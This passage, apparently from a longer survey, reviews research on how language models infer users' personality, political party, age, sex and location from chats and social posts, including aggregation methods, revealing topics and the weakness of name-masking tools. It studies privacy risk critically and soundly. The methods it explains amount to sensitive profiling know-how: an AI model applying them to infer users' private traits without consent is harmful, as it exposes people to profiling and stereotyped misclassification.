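However, this figure is not typical. It is the best result from many combinations of trait and topic, for one trait in one kind of chat, so it probably owes something to luck. The model had also learned from labelled examples, unlike GPT-4. The figure does support the suggestion by Peters and colleagues that people with real concerns reveal more than people trying out a chatbot for a study.

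News reports disagree about which traits were easiest to infer. Desmarais names agreeableness and emotional stability, and says the model struggled with conscientiousness. RBC-Ukraine's *Your ChatGPT conversations may expose your personality, researchers warn* (2026) names extraversion and neuroticism. The two lists overlap on neuroticism, the opposite of emotional stability. The rest of the disagreement could come from confusing plain accuracy, which depends on how common each class is, with the gain over the baseline.

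What chats revealed also varied by topic. Those about relationships revealed most about extraversion, and according to RBC-Ukraine, those about religion were informative about conscientiousness. A model may not need subtle inference here, because someone who asks how to reconcile with three different friends has already said something about their social life.

In *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, Wang, Li and colleagues combined 168 survey responses with 19,930 messages from ChatGPT histories to study attachment styles, people's habitual ways of relating to those they are close to. Attachment anxiety, roughly a fear of rejection or abandonment, was among the predictors of how people use or experience the chatbot. Inferring attachment style from a chat log requires such a link, but the link doesn't show how accurate the inference would be.

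### Why longer histories help, and why the gain levels off

Cögendez and colleagues' classifiers did best with longer chat histories, according to Desmarais. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard one in psychological testing, estimates how much a longer test should help, and it applies to chats as well as to questionnaire items.

Suppose a model scores each of a user's chats separately for extraversion, and that each score is

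xᵢ = T + eᵢ

where T is the part that stays the same across all of this user's chats, and eᵢ is an error specific to chat i. The errors are independent of T and of each other, and equally large on average. Now average the scores from k chats. T is unaffected, because it is the same in every chat. The errors partly cancel, which divides their variance by k. Reliability is the share of variance that comes from T, so for the average it is

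reliability = var(T) / (var(T) + var(e)/k)

Let ρ be the reliability of a single chat, which is also the correlation between scores from any two chats. Dividing through by the total variance of a single score gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

reliability of k chats = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Under the attenuation formula, the correlation with self-report rises with the square root of reliability. The earlier formula for averaging several models therefore applies here too, with r₁ as the correlation for a single chat and ρ in place of c. In this invented example, a single chat correlates with self-report at 0.15 and with any other chat at 0.10.

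| Chats | Reliability | Correlation with self-report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 93 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.47 |

The first 19 additional chats raise the correlation by 0.24. Going from 93 chats, the average in the ChatGPT study, to 1,000 raises it by only 0.02, because most of the error has already cancelled out by 93.

As with the models, there is a ceiling, r₁/√ρ, which is 0.47 in this example. It is well below 1 because T includes everything that stays constant across a person's chats, and the trait is only part of that. For example, a programmer's chats are nearly all about code, so if the model treats an interest in code as a sign of introversion, it will make the same mistake about a sociable programmer in every chat.

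The more alike a person's chats are, the sooner adding more of them stops improving accuracy much. If two chats correlate at 0.30 instead of 0.10, the limit on accuracy falls from 0.47 to 0.27, and ten chats already reach 0.25. A very long history from someone who uses ChatGPT only for work may therefore be little more informative than a short one.

The formula can also estimate how many ordinary sessions would make up for the lack of elicitation. In the GPT-4 experiment, one session with the plain assistant gave an average correlation of 0.117, and one with the assessing chatbot gave 0.443. If scores from different assistant sessions correlated at only 0.05, it would take about 48 sessions to match the assessing chatbot's result. If they correlated at more than 0.07, no number of sessions would be enough. This assumes that people's later sessions are no more revealing than the one they held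 for the experiment. The ChatGPT logs suggest that some are, but a few direct questions can still reveal more than months of routine requests.

Selecting chats may be more efficient. The formula treats all chats as equally informative, but a conversation about a divorce reveals more than one about a spreadsheet. Twenty chats on personal matters could be more useful than all 93 because each has a higher r₁.

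Psychologists also use the formula to estimate reliability from a single transcript. They split the transcript in two, score each half and correlate the results, then apply the formula with k = 2 to estimate the reliability of the whole. If the halves correlate at 0.60, the estimated reliability is 0.75. Li used split-half reliability to compare the vocational transcripts with others. High split-half reliability means that a person's answers give a consistent impression within one conversation, but they might give a different impression a month later.

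More text does not always improve personality estimates. *Rethinking Personality Assessment from Human-Agent Dialogues* introduced a Chinese data set of 1,260 rounds of dialogue between people and chatbots with different personalities. In most cases, estimates were better with fewer rounds. Similarly, in the interview studies at Kent State, the first 1,000 words gave higher correlations than the whole transcript.

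These results break the formula's assumptions, so they don't refute it. Later rounds of a conversation can drift into small talk, so they contribute less than the first ones. The formula also describes averaging separate scores, whereas researchers often give a model the entire text and ask for one score. That score depends on how the model weights each part of the text, and a long, uninformative passage can distort it. Scoring chats one at a time and averaging the results avoids this problem but misses any pattern that shows only across several chats.

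The Chinese study also found that chatbots with different personalities brought out different sides of the people they talked to. This complicates comparisons of profiles across systems, because a warm chatbot and a curt one may collect different evidence about the same person, even if they ask about the same things.

### Complete histories and chatbot memory

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) comes closest to testing a large language model on complete chat histories, but it covers demographics rather than personality. Zaman and Garimella obtained the full ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users stated facts such as their age or religion, then gave Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters and downloadable weights, increasing shares of the remaining messages,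 in steps of 5%.

For each person, the researchers recorded the point from which the model's answer was correct and stayed correct. The median was the first 5% of the history for gender and country, the smallest amount they tried, and 70% for age. These medians include only people the model eventually got right. A model that tends to guess "male" will also be right about most men from the first step without having learned anything about them, so an early correct answer does not necessarily mean that the text contained much information about the person.

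Even so, the gap between gender and age suggests that the amount of text needed depends on the attribute. Personality may well resemble age in this respect, because both are matters of degree. Testing this would require repeating the procedure with questionnaire scores in place of demographic facts.

Zaman and Garimella also estimated how much personal information a history contains. Before removing anything, they had Llama classify all 1.24 million messages that the donors had written. It classified 34.5% as containing personal information, most often about work or education. Of these messages, 11.6% concerned the user's mental state, personality or mood, which is about 4% of all messages, or 40 in a history of 1,000. On average, the first half of a history contained 52% of a person's disclosures, so users disclosed personal information almost as often in later messages as in early ones.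 Much of this information may have repeated what the user had said before, in which case it would add less than the formula predicts.

Many chatbots keep notes on their users, so they no longer have to reread old conversations. InternetUA's *ChatGPT складає психологічний профіль кожного користувача* (2026) describes a study in which 80 people used their rights under European data protection law to obtain their ChatGPT records. These contained 2,050 memory entries about 65 of the users. ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without a request from the user, and 52% contained psychological details about the user.

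Some memory entries were inferences. One person asked for bands similar to Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that they loved Nirvana, which they had not said. The guess was reasonable but could easily be wrong, for instance if the person was looking for music for somebody else. A later model reading the entry cannot distinguish it from something the user said.

The memory study counted what ChatGPT had stored but did not compare it with a personality questionnaire, so it does not measure accuracy. It also predates the more advanced memory system that OpenAI introduced in January 2026, which can summarise what it has stored. Whether a chatbot uses such notes to shape its replies is a separate question.

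*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) infers personality-style profiles from WildChat and LMSYS, two large public collections of anonymised conversations with chatbots. These users never took a personality questionnaire, so there are no answers to check the profiles against. The paper warns that the profiles can be inaccurate for individuals and reports only group statistics.

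The logs that Cögendez and colleagues collected would make a much better test because they come with questionnaire scores. If the participants' consent allows it, a researcher could have a current model estimate personality without further training, first from single chats and then from whole histories, and compare both sets of estimates with the trained classifiers' estimates for the same people.

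## Inferring political leaning

In most tests of political inference, a model has to name a party, so researchers report classification scores instead of correlations. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can tell Republicans from Democrats when they write about something other than politics.

The researchers used posts from two American websites. One was Debate.org, where two people argue for and against a proposition. The 3,511 debaters who named their party on their profiles (1,776 Republicans and 1,735 Democrats) had written 22,265 arguments. Every debate has one of 23 topic labels, and the researchers treated everything outside "Politics" as general text.

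Reddit users don't state a party, so Lee and colleagues inferred one from whether a user's comments in r/Conservative or r/democrats had received more upvotes than downvotes on average. They drew 1,000 such users at random from each community. They then collected up to 100 recent comments per person from the rest of Reddit and joined all of a person's comments in one community into a single text. To check the labels, five of the researchers read 50 comments from the two partisan communities and guessed each writer's side. The majority guess matched the label for 92% of the comments. This confirms that the comments sounded partisan, but it doesn't show how their writers vote.

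The researchers gave each text to GPT-4o and to Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model with downloadable weights. They asked each model to choose whether the writer was closer to the Republican or the Democratic Party, with no other answer allowed, and to rate its confidence from 1 to 5. They also gave Llama two worked examples, because without them it often returned answers in the wrong format.

When inferring political leaning from a single text, GPT-4o reached a macro F1 of 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit, while Llama reached 0.619 and 0.534. Guessing gives about 0.5. GPT-4o's F1 was above 0.8 when it gave its highest confidence, but no better than guessing when it gave its lowest.

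Piastra and Catellani found the opposite for personality, where GPT-4o's stated confidence did not indicate how accurate it was. This may be because a model can recognise a lack of evidence more easily for politics than for personality. A comment about a football score plainly contains no sign of a party, whereas almost any text can seem to contain some sign of extraversion.

### Combining several texts from one person

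Lee and colleagues compared three ways of turning many guesses about a person into one:

- *Majority vote* picks the party that the model named most often.
- *Confidence-weighted average* counts each guess in proportion to its confidence. With g = 1 for a Republican guess, g = 0 for a Democratic one, and c for the confidence, the score is Σcg / Σc. A score above 0.5 means Republican.
- *Maximum confidence* discards everything except the texts with the person's highest confidence score and takes a majority vote among those.

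Here is an invented user with five texts.

| Topic | Guess | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | Democratic | 1 |
| Games | Democratic | 1 |
| Films | Democratic | 2 |
| Health | Republican | 3 |
| Religion | Republican | 4 |

Majority vote gives Democratic, by three to two. The weighted average is (3 + 4) / 11 = 0.64, which gives Republican. Maximum confidence uses only the religion text and also gives Republican. If the health text had pointed to the Democrats, the weighted average would have fallen to 4/11, or 0.36, giving Democratic, while maximum confidence would still have given Republican.

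The table shows GPT-4o's macro F1.

| What GPT-4o judged | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One general text | 0.619 | 0.606 |
| A user's general texts, weighted average | 0.682 | 0.772 |
| A user's general texts, maximum confidence | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| A user's political texts, maximum confidence | 0.750 | 0.829 |

Macro F1 equals accuracy when two classes are equally common and errors fall evenly on both. GPT-4o therefore identified the correct party for roughly 69% of the Debate.org users and 80% of the Reddit users from general text. The AUC of 0.85 that Kosinski and colleagues obtained from Facebook likes would correspond to about 77% accuracy under the same conditions, if scores in both parties follow bell curves of equal width.

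Maximum confidence was the best method in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, website and type of text, even though it discards most of the evidence. On Reddit, it used an average of 2.4 of a user's 21 general texts. If guesses are independent and one is right with probability p, its ideal weight is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 1.39 at p = 0.8 and zero at p = 0.5. The weighted average instead gives a weight of 1 to the lowest-confidence guesses, which are no better than chance, and only 5 to the highest-confidence ones. Most Reddit texts received low confidence, so the noise from them adds up, which can explain why discarding them works better.

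This also supports the idea that a few revealing chats can be more useful than a complete history. But one misread text, such as a sarcastic comment, can then determine the result.

### Which topics and words reveal a party

Political debates revealed the most about users' political leaning, with GPT-4o reaching an F1 of 0.750 on Debate.org, but arguments about religion alone gave almost the same score (0.742). Science gave 0.698 and health 0.687, while sports, music, fashion and films revealed much less. The two models ranked the topics similarly, with correlations of 0.76 on Debate.org and 0.84 on Reddit. The ranking was also fairly similar across the two websites (0.67 for GPT-4o), so it depends mostly on the topics and not on one model's peculiarities.

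Topics revealed more about people's political leaning when their texts resembled political texts, and when more of the people discussing them also took part in political discussions. On Debate.org, these two measures correlated with F1 at about 0.57 and 0.63, respectively. Lee and colleagues can't fully separate the two explanations, because politically active people also use political language when discussing other topics.

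To see which words mattered, the researchers averaged GPT-4o's confidence over all the texts in a topic that contained a given word. Words such as "penny", "foods", "space" and "car" had low averages. Some of the high ones were political terms that had turned up under another heading, such as "tax" in economics, "abortion" in health and "climate" in science. Others have no political meaning on their face:

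- "Tesla" in discussions of cars
- "boomer" in entertainment
- "Taylor Swift" in music

Some of these words are informative because one party uses them more. Democrats wrote "EV", "Rivian" and "Taylor Swift" more often than Republicans did. Both parties wrote "abortion" and "minimum wage" about equally often, so for those words the model must have relied on what people said about the subject. Much of the earlier Facebook research was based on word counts, which would miss this.

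The averages don't prove that any particular word caused a guess. "Tesla" might appear in comments that also mention Elon Musk's politics. Deleting the word and asking the model again would test this, but Lee and colleagues report no such experiment.

### Political content under other headings

Some of the text labelled "general" is closely tied to politics. GPT-4o sorted Reddit communities by their descriptions, and put r/MarchAgainstNazis under society, r/Anarcho_Capitalism under philosophy and r/climateskeptics under science. Someone's posts there may reveal their politics as openly as posts in a political forum.

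To check how much this mattered, Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on half the users to recognise political texts, then used it to remove them from the other half's general material. After filtering, GPT-4o's F1 with maximum confidence was 0.670 on Debate.org, close to the 0.685 for all users without the filter. On Reddit it was 0.722, compared with 0.799.

The researchers call their findings robust, which is fair for Debate.org. The Reddit figure suggests that hidden political content accounted for part of the result, perhaps a quarter of the gain over guessing. The filter's macro F1 at recognising political texts was 0.80 on Debate.org but only 0.67 on Reddit, so it must have left some political comments in the Reddit data. The Reddit figure of 0.722 is therefore probably still too high for truly non-political comments.

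### Comparison with trained classifiers

The researchers also trained five older kinds of classifier, including logistic regression and naive Bayes, on four fifths of the data and tested them on the rest. On users' general texts, the best of these reached about 0.60 on Debate.org and 0.62 on Reddit. On the same test data, GPT-4o reached 0.65 and 0.69 without training. (These are lower than its headline figures, apparently because each test set contained only some of a person's texts.)

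Some of that lead arises because Lee and colleagues used confidence scores to combine only GPT-4o's guesses. They combined the older classifiers' guesses by majority vote because, they said, such classifiers don't produce confidence scores. But logistic regression and naive Bayes both estimate probabilities, which they could have used instead. When they also used majority vote for GPT-4o, it scored 0.63 and 0.64, only two or three points ahead.

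Another flaw favoured the trained classifiers. A few people had written a great many Debate.org arguments, and a classifier could learn to recognise those writers. When Lee and colleagues allowed at most ten texts per person, logistic regression's F1 on single general texts fell from 0.612 to 0.577, while GPT-4o's rose slightly, from 0.619 to 0.628. GPT-4o probably does at least as well as simple trained models, and it needs no labelled examples. They did not test a fine-tuned language model, which was by far the strongest method on some of the personality data.

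### What happens when some people belong to neither party

All the people in this experiment were partisans. The Debate.org users had chosen to announce a party, and the Reddit users had won approval from one side's supporters. The sample was split equally between the two parties and included no independents. None of this holds for the general public or for chatbot users.

Suppose a model classifies 80% of partisans correctly, as GPT-4o did on Reddit, and someone applies it to 900 people, a third of whom support neither party. The model must assign everyone to a party, and we assume it splits the unaffiliated people evenly between the two.

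| Actual group | Labelled Democratic | Labelled Republican |
|---|---|---|
| 300 Democrats | 240 | 60 |
| 300 Republicans | 60 | 240 |
| 300 with neither party | 150 | 150 |
| Precision | 240/450 = 53% | 240/450 = 53% |

When a third of people have no party, precision, the share of labels that are correct, falls from 80% to 53%, even though the model still tells partisans apart equally well. If the two parties are the same size and the model splits unaffiliated people evenly between them, precision is a(1 − u), where a is the accuracy among partisans and u is the share of people with no party. At the 69% accuracy on Debate.org, precision would be 46%. At 80% accuracy, if the model instead labeled 70% of unaffiliated people Democrats, precision would be 47% for the Democratic label and 62% for the Republican one.

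Unequal party sizes have a similar effect. In a group of 700 Democrats and 300 Republicans, a model that classifies 80% of each party correctly would label 380 people as Republican, 140 of whom would be Democrats.

Acting only on confident guesses could restore much of the lost precision. Suppose the model is confident about half of the partisans and right about 90% of those, but confident about only a fifth of the unaffiliated. Precision is then 75%. But nobody knows how confident these models are about people with no party, because Lee and colleagues had none to test. Someone without a party can still hold strong views on taxes or abortion, so the model might infer those views correctly but be confidently wrong about their party. Such errors would also affect replies, since ChatGPT's answers shifted towards a persona's inferred politics in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025).

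In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave two OpenAI models with web access, GPT-4o and o3, the account names of 1,384 people on X (formerly Twitter) and compared the models' guesses with survey answers. The original survey drew 43% of its participants from the United Kingdom and only 18% from the United States. The study included moderates as well as liberals and conservatives. The models inferred politics less accurately than age, sex or social class. GPT-4o was right about politics more than half of the time and o3 less than half. GPT-4o was significantly less accurate for conservatives than for the other two groups.

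The survey had five options, but the researchers counted "somewhat liberal" and "somewhat conservative" people as moderates. This made the task harder than necessary, because a model that correctly called a somewhat liberal person liberal was marked wrong. The researchers also don't report how often a model would be right by always answering "moderate", so it is unclear how much either model inferred from the accounts.

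### Politicians, statements and positions on a scale

Much higher figures come from easier material. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used a language model's internal activations to separate Republican from Democratic politicians' tweets, with an AUC of 0.945. Politicians write many of their tweets to promote their party, so this figure gives little idea of how well a model could infer an ordinary person's politics from their posts.

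Single political statements are also easy to classify. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) used Llama 3.3 to place political posts on a left–right scale. In a preliminary check, the model distinguished left-leaning from right-leaning statements with 98% accuracy on one collection and 84.5% on another. But the scale measures the post's leaning, which can differ from the user's because people see or share posts they disagree with.

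Other researchers have used language models to place people, mostly famous ones, on a continuous political scale. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025) describes work in which GPT's placement of US senators correlated highly with NOMINATE, a standard measure based on their votes. However, GPT had been trained on a great deal of news coverage about those senators, which it would not have for a stranger.

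Describing the public's political leaning may take more than one scale. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) used GPT-4.1 mini to score chatbot users' stated views on economic and social questions from −2 (strongly left) to +2 (strongly right). The two scores correlated at only 0.21 to 0.36, depending on the collection of chats, so a user's economic views are a poor guide to their social views, and a single party label hides the difference. Economic scores from a second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, correlated with those from GPT-4.1 mini at 0.71. Neither model's scores were checked against users' own accounts of their politics, so this correlation measures agreement between the models rather than accuracy.

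### Politics in chatbot conversations

Zu's main subject was how often people discuss politics with a chatbot. Of 4.30 million conversations from three public collections, 3.9% contained political content, defined broadly enough to include asking how a government benefit works. Users asked for information in 64.7% of their political messages, for help with writing in 13.0%, and for work on a document, such as a summary or translation, in 11.8%. They expressed an opinion or made an argument in only 9.4%.

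In WildChat, the largest collection, 3.3% of conversations were political, and 8.2% of those contained a stated position, which is about one in 370 of all conversations. At that rate, and if such statements were spread evenly over users, a person with 93 chats, the average in the study by Cögendez and colleagues, would have a 22% chance of having stated a political position at least once. Stated positions were much more common in conversations that people chose to share by public link, at about one in 19. People also write forum posts for an audience, so these are probably closer to the shared conversations than to private requests.

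The share of political conversations with a stated position also changes with the news. Among American users of WildChat, it rose by 8.5 percentage points when the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump. A model reading a chat history from that week would have had more evidence of the user's political leaning than usual.

When users don't state their political positions, a model has to rely on the indirect signals that Lee and colleagues studied, such as an interest in electric cars. Requests to an assistant may contain fewer of these signals, because someone who wants a spreadsheet fixed has no reason to mention their opinion of Tesla. Requests can also be misleading, since a student who asks for an essay against gun control may be completing an assignment.

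In the most direct test so far, Zaman and Garimella had Llama 3.3 infer how 212 people had voted in India's 2024 general election, besides their age and sex. The options were the ruling party, the main opposition or another party. The model did best with complete ChatGPT histories, reaching a weighted F1, which averages the classes in proportion to their size, of 0.52. It scored 0.46 with the same people's Google searches, 0.43 with their YouTube searches and 0.29 with the videos they had watched. Voting and income were the two hardest attributes to infer.

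Even 0.52 is difficult to interpret. The paper gives no score for always naming the most popular party, which could be high if most of the 212 had voted the same way. The researchers' filter for stated personal facts did not cover political opinions, so some votes may have been easy to infer from opinions people stated. There can't have been many such messages, though, because in the larger group of donors, political views made up only 1.5% of the messages with personal information, or about five in every 1,000 messages overall.

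A model may be able to infer political leaning without reading anything the person wrote. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, only the adverts that Facebook had shown to 891 Australians. Its guesses about party preference and other attributes were better than guesses based on census figures, and about as good as those of people who saw the same adverts. Facebook's advertising system had selected those adverts using its data about each user, so the model was partly recovering Facebook's profile of that user.

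## Inferring age, sex, location and other personal facts

A single sentence can reveal someone's age, sex or home city. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains online about always getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". A hook turn is a right turn made from the left-hand lane, and it is common in Melbourne. GPT-4 inferred from the comment that the writer lived there.

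### Clues and regularities

A model can get from a text to a personal fact in two ways. It can find a clue that discloses the fact or nearly does, like the hook turn. Or it can rely on a statistical regularity of style or interest, for example that more men than women ask about Linux. Bayes' rule shows how differently the two work:

odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the text if the guess is true divided by its probability if the guess is false. Suppose one in 500 commenters lives in Melbourne, and people there are 5,000 times as likely as others to mention a hook turn on their commute. One such comment then raises the odds that the commenter lives in Melbourne from 1:499 to about 10:1.

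Suppose that half of a site's users are women and that men are three times as likely as women to ask about Linux. The odds that someone who asks about Linux is a man are then 3 to 1. A model that labels everyone who asks as a man is right 75% of the time, but it misclassifies every woman among them, even though the pattern it relies on is real.

The two routes can mix. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) analyses a short text whose writer mentions the Industrial Area roundabout, which points to Doha, and remembers coming home from school in 2010 to watch the Asian Games. The paper puts the writer's age at about 28 to 33. But a schoolchild aged 6 to 17 in 2010 would be 22 to 33 in 2026, so the narrower range depends on assuming that the writer was already at secondary school.

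Researchers can try to restrict a model to clues in the conversation. The prompt in *GraphProfiler* (2026) forbids guessing from stereotypes, allows indirect clues only if they are concrete, and tells the model to answer "Unknown" otherwise. The prompt in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) instead makes Kimi, a Chinese model, choose an option for each of seven attributes, including religion and marital status, with no way to decline. If a conversation contains no clues, a model given that instruction can only guess from general patterns. *DAIQ* (2025) studies only this case, using questions with no explicit demographic information. It treats any guess as overreach, so it measures how models respond without checking whether their guesses are correct.

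### The Reddit study

Research on this kind of inference with language models began with a study by Staab and colleagues. They collected 520 public Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, and tested nine models on eight attributes. They prompted each model to act as an expert investigator playing a guessing game, reason step by step, and then give three guesses in order.

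GPT-4 did best, with a correct first guess for 85.5% of the labels. Llama 2 reached 51% with 7 billion parameters and 66% with 70 billion. One of GPT-4's three guesses was correct for 95.2% of the labels, but this figure is somewhat inflated because three guesses cover both options for sex and three of the four for relationship status.

The table shows GPT-4's first guesses, along with the number of profiles that had a usable label for each attribute.

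| Attribute | Profiles with a label | Share of the 520 profiles | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 54% | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 8% | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 32% | 91.5% |
| Location | 232 | 45% | 86.2% |
| Age | 120 | 23% | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 74 | 14% | 71.6% |
| Education | 115 | 22% | 67.8% |
| Income | 40 | 8% | 62.5% |

A guess at someone's exact age counted as correct if it was within five years of the label. Models had to name the location without a list of options, so 86% accuracy there is more impressive than a similar score on a choice between two.

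### What the 85% means

Two of the researchers read the Reddit users' profiles and labeled whatever they could tell about each person, without asking the users themselves. They rated their certainty from 1 to 5, and the test used only labels rated at least 3. That left 1,066 of a possible 4,160 labels (eight facts about each of 520 people), or 26%. For the rest, the researchers could not tell or were not sure enough.

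GPT-4's 85% accuracy therefore applies to facts that a careful human reader could work out, not to any given fact about a random Reddit user. Its correct answers cover 22% of the 4,160 possible facts. It would surely have guessed some of the rest correctly, especially sex, but we can't tell from the study how many.

The choice of comments also made the task easier. Staab and colleagues took comments only from 381 communities they considered likely to reveal personal facts, including city forums, r/AskWomen, r/beards and r/breastfeeding. The models did not see the communities' names, but a comment written for a breastfeeding forum often reveals the writer's sex anyway. The human readers did see the names, and needed them for 51 of the labels. GPT-4 inferred many of those labels from the comments alone.

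Since the labels are readers' judgements, GPT-4 is marked correct when it makes the same mistake as the readers. A wrong label can also cause a correct guess to be marked wrong. When the researchers labelled about a quarter of the data a second time, the new labels matched the original ones for 222 of 246 attributes, and GPT-4 matched 92.7% of those 222.

One part of the study avoids this circularity. It used Twitter accounts that other researchers had collected for a 2018 competition, with equal numbers of men and women. Each account had 100 tweets and was labelled with its owner's gender. GPT-4 classified 1,715 of 1,900 accounts correctly, or 90%. The best specialised model in the competition had reached 82%, though on a different set of accounts. This is strong evidence that a model can infer gender from ordinary posts, and the result is close to the 92% that Schwartz and colleagues obtained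 from Facebook updates with a trained model.

GPT-4's savings in time and money do not depend on how typical the profiles were. Labelling took the researchers 112 hours, while GPT-4 needed about 28 minutes and $20, so someone who wants to profile thousands of people no longer has to pay readers.

### Removing names and places

Staab and colleagues tested whether deleting revealing words protects against such inferences. They used a commercial Microsoft tool to detect names, places, organisations, dates, ages, numbers and sums of money in the comments, and replaced everything it found with asterisks. They then retested GPT-4 on the five attributes the tool was meant to protect: location, age, occupation, place of birth and income. Accuracy for location fell from 86% to 55%.

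The effect depended on how hard the inference was for a human, which the researchers had also rated from 1 to 5. Level 1 facts are more or less stated. For the next two levels, the researchers wrote an example in which someone remembers watching the 1969 moon landing. Inferring the writer's age is level 2 if they mention having been six at the time, and level 3 if they mention being in first grade, because the reader then also has to know how old first-graders are. At levels 4 and 5, the readers could use a search engine.

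| Difficulty | Original text | Anonymised text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 | 69.2% | 61.5% |

The tool helped most where the writer had stated the fact, and much less where the fact had to be inferred from context. Level 4 is an exception because inferences at that level often depend on a name that a reader can look up, such as a local event, and the tool removes names. The drop from 69.2% to 61.5% at level 5 is very weak evidence, because only 13 labels for these five attributes were that difficult and the drop amounts to one label.

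*Beyond PII* (2025) finds the same weakness in browser extensions that warn people before they send personal information to a chatbot. The extensions catch the name of a city but do little about a landmark that identifies it. Deleting every hint would work better, but it would also remove much of what the writer wanted to say. A chatbot can also steer the conversation towards personal facts the user hasn't mentioned.

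### Complete chat histories and people's own answers

Staab and colleagues withheld their Reddit data for privacy reasons, so later researchers had to find substitutes. *SPARC* (2026) describes two. SynthPAI contains more than 7,800 comments written by language models playing people with invented profiles. RedDust covers more than 300,000 real Reddit users, but its labels come from phrases in which the users disclosed the personal facts themselves. Neither dataset measures how well a model infers facts about real people who haven't disclosed them.

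Zaman and Garimella's study of 1,057 ChatGPT histories comes closer, because participants' age brackets and countries came from a survey and their genders from the recruitment platform's records. The scores include every participant, whether or not their messages contained a clue. The table gives weighted F1 for Llama 3.3 with the complete filtered histories, for a conventional classifier trained on text features, and for always giving the most common answer.

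| Attribute | Most common answer | Trained classifier | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The model identified gender correctly for about 76% of the people, compared with about 66% for guessing that everyone was a man. This is a much weaker result than the 98% on Reddit. The two results came from different models, different people and different rules for which people were counted, and the difference in rules alone could have a large effect. On age, the model did only slightly better than the trained classifier.

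Country guesses were correct for about 81% of people, but some of the histories may have contained explicit clues. The filter for stated personal facts did not cover location, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers also removed place names. Language was also a strong clue, since a person in this sample who writes in Portuguese is almost certainly Brazilian.

Zaman and Garimella compared ChatGPT histories with other records as sources for inferring personal facts about 212 of the Indian participants. ChatGPT histories were the best source for age (F1 of 0.54) and education (0.78). YouTube searches were best for religion (0.83, compared with 0.71 for ChatGPT), and Google searches were best for income (0.62, compared with 0.56). Several sources scored about 0.9 for gender, but 82% of this group were men, so always answering "male" would have scored 0.74.

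### Why location is easier than personality

A person's location may be absent from hundreds of messages and then obvious from one that mentions a hook turn. No single sentence establishes how extraverted someone is. A story about a party is somewhat more likely to come from an extravert, but its likelihood ratio is only a little above 1, so a model needs many such stories before the odds change much.

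Personal facts are also easier to measure than personality, where measurement problems lower the correlations. People know their own age and birthplace, and neither changes with their mood.

The advantage is smaller for facts that vary by degree. Income and education were among the hardest attributes to infer on Reddit, and age was the hardest of the three in the ChatGPT histories. A model has to place the person on a scale, and people just above and below a boundary write similarly.

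Part of the apparent gap comes from how researchers choose test cases. Personality studies score every participant, including those whose text reveals almost nothing, while the Reddit study scored only facts that a reader had already found. If personality researchers dropped every participant whose personality a human reader couldn't judge with some certainty, the personality figures would probably rise.

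### Where stereotypes produce errors

When clues run out, the remaining guesses depend on what the model associates with different groups. Zaman and Garimella read 600 of Llama's written explanations and found four recurring associations:

- technical topics with men
- technical skill with Western countries
- fluent English with the United States
- contemporary interests with youth

A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, but the errors are independent evidence for the same conclusion. The model correctly identified the sex of 89% of men but only 50% of women, and it labelled 165 of the 360 women as men. It recognised 53% of Pakistani users, compared with 95% of Indian users. In 124 cases it named a country outside the four in the study, and 113 of those answers were the United States or the United Kingdom. It placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right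 age bracket.

An average F1 score hides differences in accuracy between groups. Two systems could both score 0.76 for gender, even if one makes errors evenly and the other mostly misclassifies women. The second would be a poor basis for any claim about how the model treats female users, since it would put half of them in the wrong group.

More recent models can make similar mistakes. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness. The writers were a boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45. The boy wrote formally and cautiously, noting that happiness has many interpretations, while the man joked about season tickets for ice hockey. In one test, the models matched each answer to a writer. In another, they estimated the writers' ages without being told the options. An estimate for the boy counted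 as correct if it was a single age within three years of 17 or a range that included 17. The table shows how often the models were right about him in each test.

| Model | Matching | Estimating his age |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 92% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 19% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 10% | 0% |

Claude Fable 5's drop from 92% to 26% suggests that much of its accuracy came from having the list of options, since a model can match the three texts by comparing them without knowing how old any writer sounds. Reminding the models that people may adapt their style to their audience, as a student does for a teacher, raised one model's accuracy by 21 percentage points but did not detectably help the three weakest models.

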